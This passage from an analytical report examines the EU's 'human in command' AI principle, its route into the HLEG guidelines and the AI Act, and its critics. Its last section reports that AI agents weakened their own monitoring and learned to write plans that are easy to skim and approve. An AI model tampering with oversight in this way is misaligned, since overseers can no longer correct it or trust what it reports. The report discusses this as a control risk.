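Between the draft and the final text, the group received more than 500 comments in a six-week consultation, met representatives of the member states, and discussed further points from its own members. During this period, in January 2019, the EESC published a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2019), which contained the human-in-command wording. The EESC also asked the group to include transparency about AI that employers use to hire and assess staff, and safeguards for workers' data. Judging by the timing, the group could have borrowed the phrase from the EESC, but it could equally have borrowed it from industriAll Europe or the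 ILO's commission, which both used it that month.

Smuha, who coordinated the HLEG, and the Commission both give more credit to other bodies than to the EESC. According to Smuha, the HLEG's first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. A representative presented it at the HLEG's first meeting. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise states that the guidelines build in particular on the work of the European Group on Ethics and the Fundamental Rights Agency. The European Group's statement also argued that humans should ultimately remain in control, so the HLEG did not need the EESC for the general idea.

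The label probably did come from someone else, and UNI is one possible source. In its 2018 strategy, the European Commission named several models for the future guidelines, including UNI's ten principles but not the EESC's opinion. The group writing the guidelines had therefore been referred to a document that contained the EESC's wording under a trade union's name. Muller's membership of that group makes a direct route from the EESC more likely, since the other members had a colleague who could explain the phrase.

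### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly draws on the ethics guidelines. Recital 27 lists their seven principles and defines human agency and oversight to mean that AI is a tool that serves people and that humans can appropriately control and oversee. The phrase "human in command" does not appear in the Act, but much of the idea is in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

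Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. This is more specific than anything the EESC asked for in 2017, when it mentioned a "kill switch" without endorsing it. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, as control "at all times" would require. And they must be able to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation". The HLEG had used the same words in its definition of human in command, so that definition is probably the source.

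Article 14 gives the overseers no say in whether the system should exist or whether their employer should buy it. Lawmakers banned certain practices outright, but otherwise the companies and public bodies that make and use AI decide. The organisation that uses a high-risk system also picks the overseers, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority. In the hospital with the X-ray software, a radiologist overseeing the system could ignore its result for one patient or stop the program, but couldn't block the purchase.

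The article is also limited to high-risk systems, while the EESC's principle applied to all AI. The article does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

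The EESC gave an opinion on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, with Muller as rapporteur, as in 2017. *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German edition of the EESC's opinion (INT/940), records a vote of 225 to 3, with 6 abstentions. The Committee welcomed the proposal but complained that it lacked the idea that AI should complement human decisions instead of replacing them. In the EESC press release *AI in Europe*, Muller said the proposal lacked "the human prerogative of decision making". Article 14 of the proposal already included powers to stop and override a system, so Muller plainly did not think that these powers amounted to human in command.

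Her remedy was to reserve certain decisions for people. In 2017 the EESC had only wanted someone to work out which ones. Now it named eight fields: justice, law enforcement, social services, health care, housing, financial services, labour relations and education. In these fields, people would continue to make the decisions that had a moral side and legal or social consequences. The table compares this and other requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

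| What the EESC asked for in 2021 | What the Act provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve certain decisions for people | No general rule. Two people must usually confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, and a recital says final court decisions must stay human. | Mostly not |
| Ban social scoring by private bodies as well as public ones | The ban covers both. | Yes |
| Ban emotion recognition, except in special cases such as some health care | A ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions. | Partly |
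| Independent checks of all high-risk systems | Providers check most systems in the listed uses themselves. | Mostly not |
| A way for people to complain and get redress | People can complain to an authority and demand an explanation of some decisions. The Act creates no right to compensation. | Partly |
| Full involvement of workers in decisions about AI at work | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system. | Partly |
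| Protection from demotion or dismissal for staff who disregard a system's output | Overseers must have training, authority and support, but no specific protection. | Mostly not |

The requests that lawmakers met are poor evidence of the EESC's influence, because others wanted the same things. The Committee noted that its position on biometric recognition largely matched a joint call the EU's data protection authorities had made three months earlier. The European Parliament also pressed for wider bans and, unlike the EESC, could amend the bill.

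Lawmakers refused requests for independent checks and redress, which would have given people outside a company some power over its AI systems. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a legal handbook, criticises the final law for leaving important regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress.

### How strong is the case for each route?

The evidence of influence is strongest for European trade unions. IndustriAll Europe named the EESC as a source, and UNI reproduced the opinion's wording so closely that the influence is almost certain. The ILO's commission probably got the phrase "human-in-command" indirectly from the same circle. There is little evidence that the opinion changed binding labour law.

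The term "human in command" in the 2019 guidelines probably came from the EESC, through Muller or the unions, though a record of the drafting group's discussions could show otherwise. The EESC probably had little effect on the rest of the guidelines, because the group had other sources for the idea of human control and had put much of the substance into its draft before it used the term.

The Commission read the opinion before publishing its 2018 strategy and may have taken an idea about work from it. The opinion probably helped keep ethics and the social partners on the agenda, but it is unlikely to have changed the strategy's direction.

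The case for the opinion's influence is weakest with the AI Act. At most, the EESC gave the HLEG the term "human in command", the HLEG included in it the power not to use a system in a particular situation, and lawmakers put that power into Article 14. When the EESC asked lawmakers directly for human in command in 2021, they mostly rejected the request.

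## What are the main criticisms of the principle, and how well do they hold?

Critics have called the human-in-command principle vague and said it doesn't specify who commands. There is also much evidence that people supervise machines badly, and some reason to think that machines may sometimes resist supervision. Most of the critics were writing about human oversight in general or the HLEG's 2019 definition, so some of their objections apply more strongly to those than to what the EESC wrote in 2017.

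### Is the principle too vague?

Anderson and Fort object that human in command potentially covers every problem an AI system might cause, so designing a system to meet it is very hard. A factory that has built AI deep into its production line, for example, can't deal with every fault by switching the AI off, so they think the power to do so gives a false sense of security. They also think the term is general enough to let people avoid a harder question. It places the human outside the machine, giving orders, whereas engineers have long treated people as components of automated systems and replaced them where they could. Anderson and Fort ask whether it is ethical to treat anyone as a component, and what an ethics of human control is for if the aim is to remove the humans.

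The EESC can answer much of this criticism with the requests that accompanied the principle. The Committee wanted systems tested before use, and although engineers cannot test a product for "command", they can test whether a delivery robot stops for a child on the pavement. An inspector could check whether a warehouse let its staff help develop the scheduling software. It is also easy to tell whether a country has banned autonomous weapons or made robots legal persons.

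The request to involve workers also partly answers the harder question. Anderson and Fort want to judge a technology by how far people take part in creating it, and they propose a scale with three measures. A safety driver who sits in a self-driving car with a red stop button gets the lowest mark on two of them. They write that such a driver is "in command" under the existing term, but not "really" in command, as someone who had helped develop the algorithm would be. Two years before the HLEG wrote the definition that Anderson and Fort criticise, the EESC had asked for workers to have this kind of role.

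Their factory example is harder to answer. Once production depends on a system, the right to switch it off is of little use. At best, the principle can require managers to ask, before installing the system, how the factory could run without it. If they had no good answer, they would have to keep a manual fallback or turn the system down. This requirement follows from the idea that people must be able to change their minds, but it isn't obvious from the slogan alone.

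A vague slogan can also help people who have something to hide. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people without showing that the human has any effect. Organisations also have a legal incentive to use a human in this way, because some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, and adding a person who does very little may avoid them. "Human in command" would work at least as well as "human in the loop" for this purpose. The EESC's opinion holds up fairly well against the criticism that it is vague, but the phrase on its own doesn't, and several later texts adopted little more than the phrase.

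### Who is in command?

Only three members voted against the EESC's opinion in 2017. In January 2025, the Committee split over what human control should mean for employment law, although both sides wanted humans to be in control. The EESC's *Pro-worker AI* (2025) records that 142 members voted for an opinion that asked for more protection for workers, 103 voted against and 14 abstained. A counter-opinion from the Employers' Group lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions.

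Franca Salis-Madinier, the rapporteur, gave examples of software that hired and fired people without human supervision, and of an Amazon hiring algorithm that systematically excluded women. In the EESC's press release, she argued that talks between employers and unions were crucial to human control over the machine and often didn't happen. The majority thought existing law left gaps. In its published summary, the EESC called for a new EU legal instrument that would:

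- address the risks of algorithmic management for all workers, building on the rules that now protect people who work through digital platforms;
- give workers' representatives the assessments that employers make under data protection law;
- make providers assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before anyone deploys it.

The employers' counter-opinion states that AI must always follow the human-in-command principle, and that EU legislation on AI already does so. It lists laws that employers must obey, including a 2002 directive that requires them to inform and consult workers about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, and a 1989 directive that requires them to assess health and safety risks. Stefano Mallia, president of the EESC Employers' Group, wanted full enforcement of these laws and no new ones, and argued that changing the rules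 before they had taken effect would discourage investment. The employers also thought it wrong to treat every company like a food-delivery app. They worried that Europe was falling behind, since only 8% of EU companies used AI in 2023, and cited an OECD survey in which about four in five AI users in finance and manufacturing said that AI had improved their performance.

The employers had a point about timing, because in January 2025 the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply and nobody could know whether they were enough. Those duties still don't apply, which also weakens the employers' case, since job applicants can't yet rely on them. The counter-opinion also cites a total of 116 pieces of EU legislation, but that figure covers the EU's whole digital agenda and is weak evidence about AI at work.

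The two sides' underlying disagreement was over which human should be in command. Existing law meets much of the principle if that human is a trained manager who approves the software's shortlist. But if it is the worker, a right to information and consultation falls well short of command, because the employer can consult workers and still install the software against their wishes. The 2017 opinion leans towards workers but leaves open whether they could refuse a system, so both sides could invoke the principle in good faith.

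In *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit*, the trade union confederation ETUC calls for a directive that would let workers and their representatives "challenge and overturn" AI decisions that affect their jobs or well-being. According to industriAll Europe, the ETUC wants this right in the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act, as part of the human-in-command principle. Taken literally, this right would let a worker cancel her own dismissal, so the unions probably mean a right to have the decision reviewed. The EESC (2026) supports a right to challenge such decisions, but its summary does not mention a right to overturn them. On the employers' side, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on EP INL AI at work* (2025) again describes the existing rules as comprehensive.

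A defender of the principle could reply that it doesn't need to name a single commander, since a parliament, a hospital board and a nurse can each be in command of different decisions. This is sensible, but the principle has no rule for settling conflicts between them, such as when the board wants an AI system and the nurses don't. The 2025 debate was about conflicts of this kind.

### Can people supervise machines at all?

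Even if everyone agreed on who should be in command, that person might do the job badly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms of it. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

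*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had simulated the product, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong so often. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, because radiologists would have more reason to trust the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result for 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnosis task, in which wrong advice from AI made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

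Experience doesn't always protect people from being swayed by AI. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an online experiment with 290 people to compare AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations made them want less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A manager who looked only at the overall error rate would miss this change.

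In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended a lot on who was more skilled. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

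The pattern has lasted into the era of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 mostly newer papers and found a gap of 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the figure is less reliable than the review's size suggests. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each step, an arrangement known as human on the loop. The review measures task performance, and a society might want a human judge for reasons other than accuracy. Still, the two reviews suggest that a human supervisor adds least where AI is better than people, and the number of such tasks is growing.

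Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they require oversight that most people can't reliably provide. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green also worries that such policies make officials comfortable with bad software and leave junior staff to take the blame. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The officers had been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen a system that, according to the chief, was wrong 96% of the time.

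*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to judge when such blame is fair. In their view, an effective overseer has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. A radiologist with a few seconds for each scan can overrule the software but can hardly know when to, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for what she misses.

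Legal compliance checks may not reveal ineffective human oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that inspectors could use a checklist to assess compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An employer could truthfully report having warned its overseers about automation bias without knowing whether they ever catch an error. Experiments would be a better test, but they are expensive, and their results may not apply to other workplaces.

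Nearly all of this evidence is about people judging single outputs, which is also how Green defines oversight. Rather than let algorithms run alone, Green would require a public agency to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work, and wait for public review and approval. This is close to Muller's "if, when and how". A town council's decision not to buy face recognition, for example, doesn't depend on anyone staying alert to monitor the system.

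The evidence therefore weakens the demand for control over a running system much more than it weakens the demand for a choice about whether to use it. Boards and councils making that choice can also trust a product too much, and some may ask AI for advice. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that language models uniformly favoured the use of AI in hiring, and warns organisations not to rely on a model's opinion about whether to adopt AI. A council that approves a system also needs to find out later if the system is going wrong. It can use audits and statistics, which depend less on one person's constant attention.

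### Will machines stay controllable?

In its 2017 opinion, the EESC assumed that people would be able to control machines. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, have made this less certain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how hard agents are to supervise. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission, so users get tired and approve things without looking. Users also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes because they no longer practise them. If developers train the agent on these careless approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to skim and accept.

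This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is thin, such as users' own accounts of losing concentration. But its remedies are practical. An organisation can have overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's, do some of the work without AI, and take turns. It can plant errors to see whether they notice. It can also decide in advance what the agent may do without approval, the kind of decision Muller meant by "how". Other remedies are hard to reconcile with the 2017 opinion. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly people approve an agent's actions, and admit that this is workplace surveillance, which the EESC had complained about.

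Giving supervisors more rest does little to help if an agent interferes with supervision. OpenAI has reported cases of agents weakening their own monitoring, according to ABC News (October 2026). Billings had asked for automation predictable enough for a pilot to monitor, but the autopilots of 1991 did not disable the pilot's instruments. Such tampering would also undermine the larger decisions, because a hospital board can't sensibly decide whether to keep a system if it has false information about what the system does.

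Microsoft's answer is a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that instructs the model itself to rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). The model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The EESC's 2017 text sets out what lawmakers, companies and social partners should do about AI, and contains no instructions for the machines themselves.

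If it worked, a code like Microsoft's could stop a model from tampering with its monitoring when nobody is watching, which no law or works council can do. But training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The company plans to use a revised version from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, and Microsoft can rewrite it. Making a model obedient doesn't settle who gives it orders, so even a perfectly controllable model might time a warehouse worker's toilet breaks if the employer told it to.

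The EESC's approach can partly work even when a model doesn't follow human instructions. A regulator can keep the model off the market, a hospital can refuse to buy it, and a court can make its maker pay for the damage. But institutions can't stop a running agent they haven't noticed, so they need models that don't resist control. They should not rely on a company's assurance that its models meet this requirement, and the safety tests that the EESC asked for in 2017 would be one way to check.

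In 2017 the Committee had good reason to worry more about AI already in use than about superintelligence, but it was wrong to treat control over very capable machines as a separate problem for later. The agents that weakened their own monitoring were not superintelligent, and companies now use agents for ordinary office work. The Committee asked for money to study AI's social effects, but on superintelligence it only repeated that people should be able to keep control. Research into how to keep that control would have been worth funding even if superintelligence never came.
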